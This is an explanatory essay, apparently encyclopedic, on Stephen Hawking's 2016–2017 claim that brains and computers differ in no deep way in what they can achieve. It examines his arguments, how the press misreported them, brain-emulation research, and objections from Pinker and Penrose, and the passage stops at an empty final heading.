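# Stephen Hawking's claim that there is "no deep difference" between what brains and computers can achieve

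## What did Hawking say, and on which occasions?

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge. He worked on black holes and the origin of the universe, and *A Brief History of Time* (1988) made him one of the best-known scientists alive. In his last years he also spoke often about artificial intelligence (AI). Alongside his famous warnings about AI, he made a less famous claim that there is "no deep difference" between what brains and computers can achieve. He concluded that computers could in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. He said so in Cambridge in 2016 and again in Beijing and Lisbon in 2017, in slightly different words each time.

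### Cambridge, 19 October 2016

Hawking gave the earliest of these speeches at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute that studies what AI may do to human life. Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley take part in it. *Ambitious new centre launches at University of Cambridge* (Arnstein, 2016) describes its initial £10 million grant as unprecedented. The centre's first projects included work on regulating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and on how far people can trust and understand AI systems.

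The speech is about 400 words long in the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016), on the centre's site, has the same text and a recording. Hawking began by joking that people spend a great deal of time on history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. He then said that human intelligence had produced everything civilisation has achieved, from mastering fire to understanding the cosmos.

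Hawking then made the claim in two sentences. In the first, which begins "I believe", he said there is no "deep difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can. In the second, he concluded that "computers can, in theory, emulate human intelligence — and exceed it". He went on to describe the state of the field, mentioning self-driving cars, a computer's victory at the board game Go, and large investments. The possible benefits he listed were an end to disease and poverty and the repair of some of the damage industry has done to nature. The dangers were autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", economic disruption, and an AI with a will that conflicts with ours.

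The two sentences, a statement of belief and an inference from it, connect the halves of the Cambridge speech. If intelligence produced civilisation, and machines can match or exceed human intelligence, then the arrival of such machines is an event on the scale Hawking went on to describe. He gave no reasons for the first sentence, which is unsurprising in a speech of welcome. He mentioned Go and self-driving cars as "signs of what is to come", but he was describing the pace of progress and did not offer them as evidence that brains and computers can achieve the same things. His grounds appear elsewhere, chiefly in the argument from the brains of earthworms in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (2018), a chapter of a posthumous book.

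### What the words mean

*Emulating* a system means reproducing what it can do, whether or not by copying its inner workings. A pocket calculator emulates a clerk's arithmetic without resembling the clerk's brain. A machine could therefore satisfy Hawking's conclusion by reaching the same results as a brain in a different way, without anyone scanning or modelling a brain. *Exceeding* human intelligence, in the sense that worried him, means outperforming people across most intellectual tasks. Writers on the subject call a machine that does this superhuman AI.

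Something is possible *in theory* if logic and the laws of physics allow it, and possible *in practice* if people could do it with the time, data, energy and knowledge they have. For example, a program could in theory play perfect chess, and determine whether White can always force a win, by following every possible line of play to its end. Such a program is easy to write, but no machine that could be built would finish running it, because there are too many possible games.

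Perfect chess is also an example of a *computable* problem, which means that a computer following a step-by-step procedure could solve it given enough time and memory. Some problems are not computable. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Hawking did not use the word "computable" in Cambridge, but his claim depends on the idea. If human brains could do something that is not computable, no ordinary computer could do it, however large or fast, and that would be a clear example of a deep difference.

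Philosophers call the view behind the claim *substrate independence*, though Hawking did not use the term. It holds that an ability depends on how a system is organised, not on the material, or substrate, it is made of. Two people can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces, on a screen or by post, and on this view intelligence can likewise exist in materials other than living tissue. Hawking's use of the word "biological" reflects this view. He granted that a brain is a living thing and a computer is not, but denied that this limits what the computer can achieve.

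Hawking did not define "deep". In 2016, brains and computers differed a great deal in what they could do. A computer had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, but no computer could keep up an ordinary conversation for long. The natural reading is that Hawking regarded such gaps as temporary or superficial, and meant that every kind of achievement possible for a brain is also possible for some computer that could exist. Because the claim covers all computers that could exist, the abilities of computers in 2016 could support it by showing that a computer can do a particular task, but their failures could not refute it.

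Hawking's word "achieved" limits his claim to what brains and computers can accomplish. In Cambridge he said nothing about consciousness, or whether a computer could have subjective experiences. A machine that proved theorems, ran companies and wrote good novels without feeling anything would fully confirm his claim. The objection that computers can never feel therefore does not count against the claim as he worded it, unless the objector can also show that some achievement requires feeling. His remark that AI might develop "a will of its own" comes closest to the subject of inner life, but it can also be read as describing behaviour, because a system could pursue goals its makers did not want whether or not it experienced wanting them.

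### Beijing and Lisbon, 2017

Hawking repeated the claim on 27 April 2017 in a video address that opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) in Beijing, a large meeting of the Chinese technology industry. The Chinese science outlet Zhishi Fenzi published the English text with a translation under the title *霍金最新演讲* (2017) ("Hawking's latest speech"). The address is several times as long as the Cambridge speech and covers nuclear weapons, open letters on AI and a European Parliament report on robots. This time he said there was "no real difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve. His conclusion is almost word for word the same and still includes "in theory".

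Taken strictly, the new adjective, "real", is a little stronger than "deep", because denying a real difference could rule out even shallow ones. But the change in wording is little reason to think that Hawking had changed his mind. The printed Chinese translation has a phrase that means "no essential difference", which is closer to the Cambridge wording, and nothing else in the speech suggests a change of view.

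Directly after this conclusion, Hawking said, "But we don't know." He may have been doubting the conclusion itself and admitting that computers might never match people. Or he may have been talking about the consequences, since his next sentence says that we therefore cannot know whether AI will help us, ignore us or destroy us. The history of the passage favours the second reading. In December 2014, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted both Hawking and Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter said that we "cannot quite know what will happen if a machine exceeds our own intelligence", and so could not know whether it would leave us "infinitely helped", sidelined or destroyed. Hawking's Beijing speech lists the same three fates in nearly the same words, and likewise argues that we cannot know which to expect because of something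 else we don't know. It also says that clever machines would "swiftly destroy millions of jobs", which was the BBC reporter's phrasing in 2014. Whoever drafted the speech seems to have had the article to hand. Carpenter plainly meant that we don't know what will happen after machines overtake us.

Chinese scientists and business people asked questions after the address. Fu Sheng, the head of the software company Cheetah Mobile, asked whether the human soul might exist in some quantum form or in a higher dimension. Hawking answered that recent advances, such as computers winning at chess and Go, show "no essential difference between the human brain and a computer". He added that his colleague Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, held the contrary opinion, and that he himself regarded the afterlife as a fairy story. His statement about the brain was bolder than his prepared one because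 it compared the brain and the computer directly, rather than what they can achieve. He also offered evidence this time, though it is thin for so broad a statement. A win at Go shows that a computer can match people at Go, but leaves open whether it works as a brain does or could match people at everything else. Since the remark was a brief reply to a question about souls, the prepared sentences are the better guide to his position.

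The last of the three occasions was the opening night of Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 6 November 2017. Hawking again appeared by video, on the main stage of the Altice Arena, according to Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017). The journalist Lucy Ingham heard the talk and quoted it at length a few months later, in the month Hawking died, in *The Rise of Powerful AI Will Be Either the Best or the Worst Thing* (2018). In her version, Hawking treated the claim as something his listeners already knew, saying he was "on record" as seeing no real difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve. Unlike in the earlier speeches, he also said that "there is unlimited potential for what the human mind can learn and develop", and he qualified his conclusion that computers can in theory match and surpass human intelligence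 with the words "if my reasoning is correct".

Hawking's conclusion always depended on the belief behind it, and the condition he stated in Lisbon made that explicit. It is less clear why he mentioned "unlimited potential". Perhaps he meant that if the human mind has no fixed limit, and computers can achieve whatever brains can, then computers have no fixed limit either. That would support the "emulate" half of his conclusion, even for a mind without limits. But it fits poorly with "exceed", because it is not obvious how anything could go beyond a potential that has no limit.

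Hawking also said "We just don't know" in Lisbon, right after saying that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst. This placement shows that he meant we don't know how things will turn out, which was unclear in the Beijing text.

### Quotations that people merge, and reports that changed the claim

Hawking freely reused his own sentences, which is one reason the press mixes up quotations from different years. The best-known quotation, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", originated in his reply to a BBC question in 2014 about the new system that helped him to speak, not in any of the three speeches. He repeated it in Beijing, introducing it as something he had "said in the past". China Daily (2017) left those words out and printed the line as though it were new.

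Hawking first wrote that AI may be the biggest event in history, and also the last, in May 2014, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. He repeated the idea in Cambridge and in Beijing. In all three speeches he said that powerful AI will be "either the best, or the worst thing" to happen to humanity, and the 2014 article contains an earlier version of that line too. He used the phrase "worst event in the history of our civilisation" in Lisbon. At a London conference covered by CIO's *Zeitgeist 2015* (2015), he forecast that computers will overtake people within a hundred years. He expressed the fear that AI "may replace humans altogether" in an interview with the magazine Wired, as International Business Times' *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'replace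 humans altogether'* correctly noted. Years later, LADbible's *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died* presented the Wired remark as his final warning, alongside the 2014 line.

Much of the coverage reported Hawking's warning about AI but left out his argument about brains and computers. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) gave a fair summary of the hopes and fears he voiced in Lisbon but didn't mention the argument. CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) did much the same after the Beijing speech. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking*, on the Cambridge launch, quoted both sentences of the argument in full, but its headline asked whether AI would "kill or save humankind". People who read only the headlines would have learned that Hawking was frightened of AI, but not why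 he thought such machines were possible.

Other reports included the claim but altered it. Grace Shao's account of the Beijing speech for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, *Day one of GMIC* (Shao, 2017), dropped the word "real" from inside the quotation marks, which made Hawking appear to believe there was no difference of any kind. China Daily kept "no real difference" but replaced Hawking's conclusion, that computers can in theory match and exceed us, with the conclusion that the real question is how to balance AI's benefits against its pitfalls. After Lisbon, UPI (2017) turned a possibility into a forecast by reporting him as saying that "AI will be able to emulate and exceed human intelligence", when he had said that computers *can, in theory*, do so.

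The Russian broadcaster RT departed furthest from the Beijing text. According to RT's *Stephen Hawking warns humans could be 'superseded' by supercomputers* (2017), Hawking believed that "technology has advanced to the point where" a human brain and a computer can achieve the same things. The Beijing text contains no such claim. Immediately below, RT printed his sentence containing "in theory" but omitted the words "It therefore follows", so readers could not see that it was the conclusion of an argument. RT's version was false of the computers of April 2017, and anyone could have refuted it by naming an everyday task at which they still failed. Hawking's own claim was about what computers could ever do, so such failures don't count against it.

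## What reasons did he give, and does the conclusion follow?

Written out in steps, with one assumption he left unspoken, Hawking's Cambridge argument runs:

1. There is no deep difference between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can achieve.
2. Human intelligence is something that a biological brain achieves (unspoken).
3. Therefore a computer can, in theory, emulate human intelligence.
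4. Therefore a computer can, in theory, exceed human intelligence.

The conclusion that computers can emulate human intelligence does follow, but it nearly restates the premise. If a computer can achieve whatever a brain can, and a brain achieves intelligence, then a computer can achieve intelligence. The argument is unlikely to change anyone's mind, because people who doubt that a computer could match human intelligence will doubt the premise for the same reason.

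The conclusion that computers can exceed human intelligence does not follow. If brains and computers can achieve the same things, the best possible computer can only match the best possible brain. Read strictly, the premise even counts against the conclusion, because a computer that far outperformed every brain would be a deep difference in what the two can achieve. Hawking could reply that he meant only that computers can achieve everything brains can, and perhaps more. That removes the conflict, but he still gave no reason in Cambridge to believe that computers can achieve more.

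### The missing premise

Hawking needed a reason to think that computers could exceed the human level, and there are several. If a computer could emulate one person's thinking, engineers could increase what it achieved without any new discovery about intelligence. First, they could run the same program on a faster computer. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and the thinking of a forty-year career in about a fortnight. Engineers could also give it more memory, and they could copy it so that a thousand emulations worked on a thousand problems after only one had gone through school.

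There is also little reason to expect human brains to be near the limit of intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited supply of energy all restricted the brain's size. Evolution also didn't shape it for subjects such as algebraic number theory, which did nothing for our ancestors' survival. A data centre has none of these restrictions. It would be a strange coincidence if a brain formed under them were also the best thinking machine that physics allows. This makes the conclusion probable rather than proven, but anyone who already accepts that computers can "emulate" human intelligence can reasonably conclude that they can "exceed" it.

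### The earthworm argument

Hawking gave a fuller argument in May 2015, at a Google conference outside London. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, announced the talk and called it "A Brief History of Intelligence". Tech Monitor quoted part of the argument, and the posthumous chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* contains all of it. Hawking had already used its central example, the worm, in a 1997 exchange with Penrose. The argument has two premises:

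1. There is no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes.
2. Evolution implies that there can be no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a human's.
3. Therefore computers can, in principle, emulate human intelligence, or even better it.

This version improves on the Cambridge one because its premises are about how brains work, which could give someone a reason to accept the conclusion about what computers can achieve. But both premises need testing.

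Taken literally, the premise about worms is false. Neuroscientists know most about a different worm, the millimetre-long *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, describes a nervous system quite unlike a laptop. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to fire all-or-nothing pulses, and others use signals that vary smoothly in strength. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act outside the direct connections between neurons. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of cells, the signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict.

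Hawking probably meant something looser. Earlier in the chapter he described brains as taking in information from the senses, processing it and sending the results to the muscles. On this reading, a worm's brain turns inputs into outputs by physical steps that a computer could calculate. Smoothly varying signals are no obvious obstacle, because a computer can calculate them to as many decimal places as the task requires. If the premise is true in this sense, it should be possible to write a program that does what a worm does.

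### How well can computers reproduce worms and flies?

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" more narrowly than Hawking, who used it for any model that matches a brain's outputs. They apply it only to a model that produces those outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, and they call a model that merely matches the outputs a simulation.

Biologists published a map of the worm's wiring, called a connectome, in 1986. Forty years later, no program does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its nervous system gets no feedback from its body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, does include that feedback. Its 136 model neurons, fewer than half the number in a real worm, drive a body with 96 muscles. It reproduces only one kind of behaviour, zigzagging towards a chemical attractant.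 Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. To predict about two minutes ahead, they would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Work on the fruit fly has gone surprisingly well, even though its brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled nearly all of them with one simple rule: a neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They took the wiring from a map of the fly's neural connections, called a connectome, and tuned one number for the whole brain, using what biologists knew about how flies respond to sugar. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report Shiu co-wrote, the model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that experimenters could check, mainly about feeding and grooming.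 A model this crude could hardly have done so well unless much of the behaviour depended on the wiring, which a computer can copy. But the model omits a lot, including the direct electrical links between neurons and most of the chemistry that alters a fly's responses when it is hungry or aroused.

Shiu also belongs to the team behind a virtual fly that attracted wide attention in March 2026. It walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems explains in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that the 2024 brain model exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. The company acknowledges several shortcuts. The virtual fly uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body, and the team chose by hand how strongly these affect movements such as turning. Separate software,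 trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The fly's vision barely affects its behaviour, and it learns almost nothing.

Researchers at the University of Washington replied with a kind of parody, *The digital sphinx*, in which they attached a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. A lifelike walk is therefore poor evidence that the brain model behind it is right. The peer reviewers mostly welcomed the warning but questioned the paper's rigour. Two of them pointed out that a worm's crawling is also rhythmic, so its circuits may have helped produce the walk. Another wanted to see whether a random network would have done as well.

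The sphinx meets Hawking's Cambridge standard, because he asked only what a machine can achieve, not how. His earthworm argument sets a higher standard, because it starts from how the worm's brain works. Nobody has met that standard for a worm or a fly. In September 2026, after a new fly connectome had inspired a wave of videos of virtual flies playing computer games, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". He explained that a connectome records how many connections two neurons share, but not their exact strength or delays.

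Zanichelli and colleagues attribute these failures to missing measurements. An ordinary home computer is powerful enough to simulate the worm, but nobody has recorded the activity of more than about half its neurons at once. They report no process in the worm that a computer could not in theory calculate. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the report, considers the emulation of a human brain inevitable and probably a few decades away. The work on worms and flies is still too incomplete to confirm that forecast. So far it is consistent with Hawking's premise about worms but does not establish it.

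### Can small changes add up to a difference in kind?

Hawking's other premise is weaker, because small steps can add up to a difference in kind. Evolution usually works by small steps, and no parent in the line that led to us had a child with a different kind of brain. (Earthworms are our distant cousins, so the line between us runs through a common ancestor.) But it does not follow that earthworm and human brains are alike in kind. Water cooled one degree at a time still freezes, and birds descend by small steps from animals that could not fly. In computing, adding a few components to a machine that performs one fixed calculation can turn it into one that runs any program.

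Worms differ greatly from mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that results from the worm are hard to extend to other animals, partly because its signals are smooth and partly because it has no clear counterpart to many higher mental abilities. Mineault adds that wiring largely determines how a fly's brain works, whereas learning shapes the mammalian cortex much more. But worms do share many of our neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

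Hawking did not need so strong a premise, however. Human brains could differ in kind from worm brains and still do nothing that a computer couldn't do. Language may be a difference in kind, but that alone doesn't mean computers can't use it. He needed to claim only that evolution never added a process that computers cannot reproduce. The gradualness of evolution supports even that claim only weakly, because natural selection could have produced such a process in small steps, as it did flight. Evolutionary history can't settle whether it did, which is a question about physics and the brain.

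To support the words "or even better it", Hawking said that we are smarter than our ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Both examples count against the view that nothing can be more intelligent than whatever produced it. The Einstein example does not show that anything can be more intelligent than humans, since Einstein was human. The comparison with our ancestors is more useful because it shows that the highest level of intelligence on Earth has risen before, and it would be odd if humans happened to have reached the limit set by physics.

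### The argument from physical law

Hawking's other argument is from physics and doesn't depend on the example of worms. In the 2014 newspaper article he wrote with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, and again in the posthumous chapter, he observed that no physical law prevents particles from being organised to perform "even more advanced computations" than the particles in human brains do.

This directly supports the claim that computers can "exceed" human intelligence, the weakest part of the Cambridge argument. Physics does limit thinking machines, since no signal can travel faster than light, but nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, roughly three million times slower. A machine with the brain's design and faster signals would already be a better arrangement of particles.

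But the argument shows only that a better physical machine is possible, while Hawking's conclusion was about computers. That machine might be a larger living brain, or a device that works in a way no computer can imitate. To reach a conclusion about computers, Hawking needed the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that a computer could in principle simulate whatever any physical system does. It is named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, but their own thesis concerned only what a person can calculate by following rules.

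Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) review its standing most fully in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*. They distinguish a bold version, which covers every physical system, from a modest one, which covers only physical systems that compute. The modest version would be enough for Hawking's argument if brains, and whatever might improve on them, were certain to be computing systems. Critics dispute that brains are, so the bold version was safer for Hawking to use.

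In 1980 Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, proved part of the thesis by showing that an ordinary computer can match any machine in a broad class. These machines change in separate steps according to fixed rules, have parts no smaller than a certain size, and transmit no influence faster than light. Gandy excluded devices that depend on continuously varying quantities, so his proof does not obviously cover brains.

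Copeland and colleagues argue that it does not even cover every machine that meets his physical conditions. Einstein's theory of gravity permits spacetimes where a computer's endless lifetime fits inside one hour of an observer's past. In their example, such a computer runs a program and signals to the observer if the program stops. If the hour passes without a signal, the observer knows that the program will never stop. Together, the computer and observer would have solved the problem that Turing proved no ordinary computer can solve. Proposals for building such a device involve huge rotating black holes, and physicists and philosophers dispute whether it is physically possible.

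There are other possible exceptions. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a standard equation for waves can turn computable inputs into outputs that no computer could calculate, but nobody knows whether the required inputs occur in nature. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every quantum material of a certain type, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But Hawking needed only that a computer could simulate each physical system step by step, which might be possible even if it couldn't answer every general question about how such systems behave.

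Copeland and colleagues conclude that the bold thesis is an open empirical question, and that they know of no evidence against it. This leaves Hawking in a respectable position, but his argument from physical law depends on a hypothesis that may turn out to be false. Even if the thesis is true, it puts no limit on how long a simulation may take. If a machine were superior to us because it thought quickly, a computer that took a century to simulate each of its thoughts would not be superior.

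### Chalmers's more careful version

The philosopher David Chalmers had already published a stricter argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that the human brain is a machine, and that people will be able to emulate it before long, by which he meant within centuries. If they do, he said, there will be AI of at least human level. He concluded that such AI will exist before long unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it.

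Chalmers's opening premise serves the same purpose as both of Hawking's premises about worms. Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, and he applied that description directly to the human brain. He did not need to reason from a simpler animal to humans, so the objection about differences in kind does not affect his argument.

Chalmers's premise that people will be able to emulate the brain is a prediction, so it is riskier than Hawking's Cambridge argument, which concerned only what is possible in theory. Like Hawking, Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce the brain's law-governed behaviour. This is the physical Church–Turing thesis applied only to brains, so Chalmers could be right even if black holes can do things that computers can't.

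Hawking and Chalmers held similar views on the step from emulation to human-level AI. Chalmers was concerned with how an emulation would behave, and he treated whether it would be conscious as a separate question. Hawking likewise spoke of what computers can achieve.

The two arguments differ most over the step from matching human intelligence to exceeding it. Chalmers made this step a separate premise, which the Cambridge argument lacked, and defended it separately. He argued that people will probably create human-level AI by an *extendible* method, meaning one that they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning may be such a method. He conceded that brain emulation is not obviously one, because once a copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate will not make it cleverer. He said the same of ordinary biological reproduction, which is a problem for Hawking's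 remark about Einstein's parents. They had an exceptionally clever child, but not by a method that anyone could improve and repeat. Chalmers thought that emulations could still speed progress towards greater intelligence, by running on faster hardware or in large groups, or by letting researchers modify them.

### Does "exceeding" human intelligence mean anything?

All of these arguments assume that one thing can be more intelligent than another in some general way. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, disputed that assumption in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange on Aaronson's blog (Aaronson, 2022). He was not replying to Hawking, but if he was right, Hawking's phrase "and exceed it" has no clear meaning.

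Pinker called the idea of general intelligence "meaningless" when applied to machines. He argued that definitions of it are either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", or magical, like a power to solve any problem. He proposed that intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, a clever move in basketball is stupid if you are trying to lose. On this view, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and the future will bring "better and better gadgets" rather than a machine that is simply more intelligent than us.

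Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added sped-up versions of other great scientists and writers, all working together. If nearly everyone would call the result superintelligent, he argued, then the concept makes sense, and whether anyone can build it is a question for engineers.

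Pinker objected that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's belief that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Speed also has limited value in science. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a search that is merely a thousand times faster gets little further, and thinking faster does not speed up experiments. Aaronson answered that his imaginary AI already had Einstein's gift for finding short cuts through the possible theories, because it was a copy of Einstein. He had added only the speed, so as not to assume anything that might be impossible. This answers the point about searching but not the one about experiments, since an Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would still spend much of his time waiting for results.

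*Einstein-Years* (2022), a post on the physicist's blog 4 Gravitons, raised a different doubt, suggesting that one genius working for a thousand years might eventually run out of ideas. It noted that the real Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that failed. But a simulated community of scientists would not have this problem, because new geniuses would arise over the years. A century of physicists found the Standard Model, the present theory of fundamental particles, which Einstein alone would not have found in that time.

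When the debate resumed the following month, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define and would recognise those powers, he said, but they are a product of human imagination and do not correspond to any single thing that could exist. Aaronson replied that this was a new objection. If we would recognise superintelligence, he argued, then the word means something, and whether it could exist is a question about physics and evolution. He addressed that question with his argument about the birth canal.

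Pinker's criticism works against anyone who treats intelligence as a substance that a machine could have in unlimited amounts. It is weaker against Hawking, whose claim doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, since computers can be compared with people one task at a time. Pinker himself expected machines to keep improving at particular tasks. If they came to do most tasks better than people, it would matter little to Hawking's claim whether the result was one superintelligent machine or a very large collection of gadgets.

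## Is there anything a brain does that a computer cannot?

Roger Penrose, the colleague whom Hawking mentioned in Beijing, spent decades arguing that there is. The two had done celebrated work together on black holes, but they disagreed about minds. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose sorted opinion about minds and computers into four positions, which Chalmers quoted in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). In plain words, they are:

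- A. All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computations is enough to produce conscious awareness.
- B. The brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer could simulate that activity, but the simulation would not be aware of anything.
- C. The brain's physical activity produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate that activity properly.
- D. Science cannot explain awareness at all.

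Hawking spoke only of what brains and computers can achieve, so he could have accepted either A or B. Position C, which Penrose held, contradicts Hawking's claim. Chalmers pointed out that D answers a different question, since someone could think awareness inexplicable and still expect computers to do everything people do.

Penrose was talking about behaviour as well as inner life. In a summary of his earlier book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) wrote that computation could never properly simulate even the "outward manifestations" of consciousness. He guessed that no ordinary computer would properly pass the Turing test, at least in the foreseeable future. In that test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

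### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's main argument starts from a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so explicit that a computer could apply them and, given unlimited time, print every statement the system can prove. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

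For any such system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it cannot prove this one, because a proof would make the statement false. The statement is therefore true, so anyone who knows that the system is sound knows a truth that the system cannot prove.

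Gödel's own statements are artificial, but there are more natural examples. The paperback of Penrose's debate with Hawking, by Penrose, Shimony and colleagues (2000), has an appendix on one of them, Goodstein's theorem. It concerns sequences like the one that starts with 4, written as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 gives 3³, or 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. Writing 26 in powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 again gives 41. The next numbers are 60 and 83. The sequence grows for a very long time but eventually falls to zero, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches zero, whatever number it starts with. The standard axioms of arithmetic, named after Giuseppe Peano, are too weak to prove this, but the stronger axioms of set theory can, and a computer can work with those too. The example therefore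 shows only that people can go beyond one particular formal system, while Penrose needed to show that they can go beyond all of them.

He argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose a computer could recognise exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can. Then some formal system, F, captures her ability.
2. She examines F and sees that it is sound.
3. She therefore knows that F's Gödel statement is true.
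4. F cannot prove that statement.
5. So she recognises a truth that F does not capture, which contradicts the supposition.

The weak step is the assumption that she can see that F is sound. If F describes a whole brain, it could be too complicated for anyone to check. Penrose knew this and concluded only that mathematicians do not rely on any method of calculation that they could *know* to be sound. Chalmers agreed but saw no threat to AI in this, because a brain could follow a sound program without its owner being able to tell that the program was sound.

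Penrose answered that she could check F, because it would consist of axioms she found obvious and rules she already trusted. Chalmers thought this was one of the least convincing parts of the book, because a simulated brain would take in a statement, process it, and output "yes" or "no" rather than list axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself.

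Penrose also had a subtler argument, which Chalmers took more seriously and which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. The mathematician supposes that F captures all her powers of reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so F must then be sound too. Adding the supposition to F gives her a slightly larger system, which must also be sound. She can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel statement is true, but the system can't prove it, even though it now contains everything she has to reason with. She has gone beyond her own powers, which is impossible, so the supposition must be false.

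Chalmers could find no obvious mistake in this, but he came to think that the fault lay in the seemingly innocent claim that she knows her own reasoning to be sound. Take the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believes it, she believes something false. She is certain that she never believes anything false, so she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is what the sentence means, so she has concluded that it is true, and therefore believes it. Any reasoner certain of its own soundness would reach this contradiction, whether or not it was a computer. So when Penrose reached a similar contradiction, he had no good reason to reject the assumption that a computer could match her.

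In his reply, Penrose (1996) restricted the argument to statements that a particular computation will never stop. Gödel's statements can take this form but "I do not believe this sentence" cannot, so mathematicians could trust their own methods within these limits without paradox. This avoids Chalmers's contradiction, but the argument still relies on the supposition "I am F", which is not a statement of the permitted type. Penrose admitted that one might worry about how a formal system could use this supposition, and referred readers to his book.

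Penrose also said that the real reason for his view was the simple argument, not the subtler one. It had persuaded him as a graduate student in the early 1950s, when his opinions were close to position A. He listed the ways critics avoided its conclusion, such as by supposing that the brain runs an unknowable program or that its reasoning is fundamentally unsound. "All right, these are logical possibilities," he wrote, but he doubted that they were plausible. On this account, Gödel's theorem leaves open the possibility that computers can match mathematicians, but Penrose found the computational explanations harder to believe than the alternative.

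Another objection to Penrose's argument is that mathematicians make mistakes, and a theorem about sound systems does not apply to a computer that is allowed to make them too. Penrose replied that mistakes can be corrected, and that he was concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He conceded that it may seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he thought it would then be hard to explain how they come so close to the ideal. The concession matters because Hawking's claim is about what biological brains can achieve, and they have limited time and lapses of attention, unlike an ideal mathematician.

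In *Can computers become conscious?*, his reply to Penrose at a 2016 symposium, Aaronson said that Penrose might be able to see which formal systems are consistent (free of contradictions), but that he himself had to "fumble around and use trial and error". He said he would bet his left leg on the consistency of Peano's axioms, and that the usual axioms of set theory seemed all right. When he considered adding one particularly strong axiom about infinite sets, he said "Beats me". Gödel's theorem does not prevent a computer from guessing in the same way. Turing made much the same point in his famous paper on machine intelligence, decades before Penrose wrote.

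This is the best reply to the argument because it doesn't depend on finding a subtle flaw in the logic. Penrose needed people to have a reliable power to recognise mathematical truth that no program could have, but even people who are good at mathematics are sometimes wrong.

### Hawking and Penrose in print

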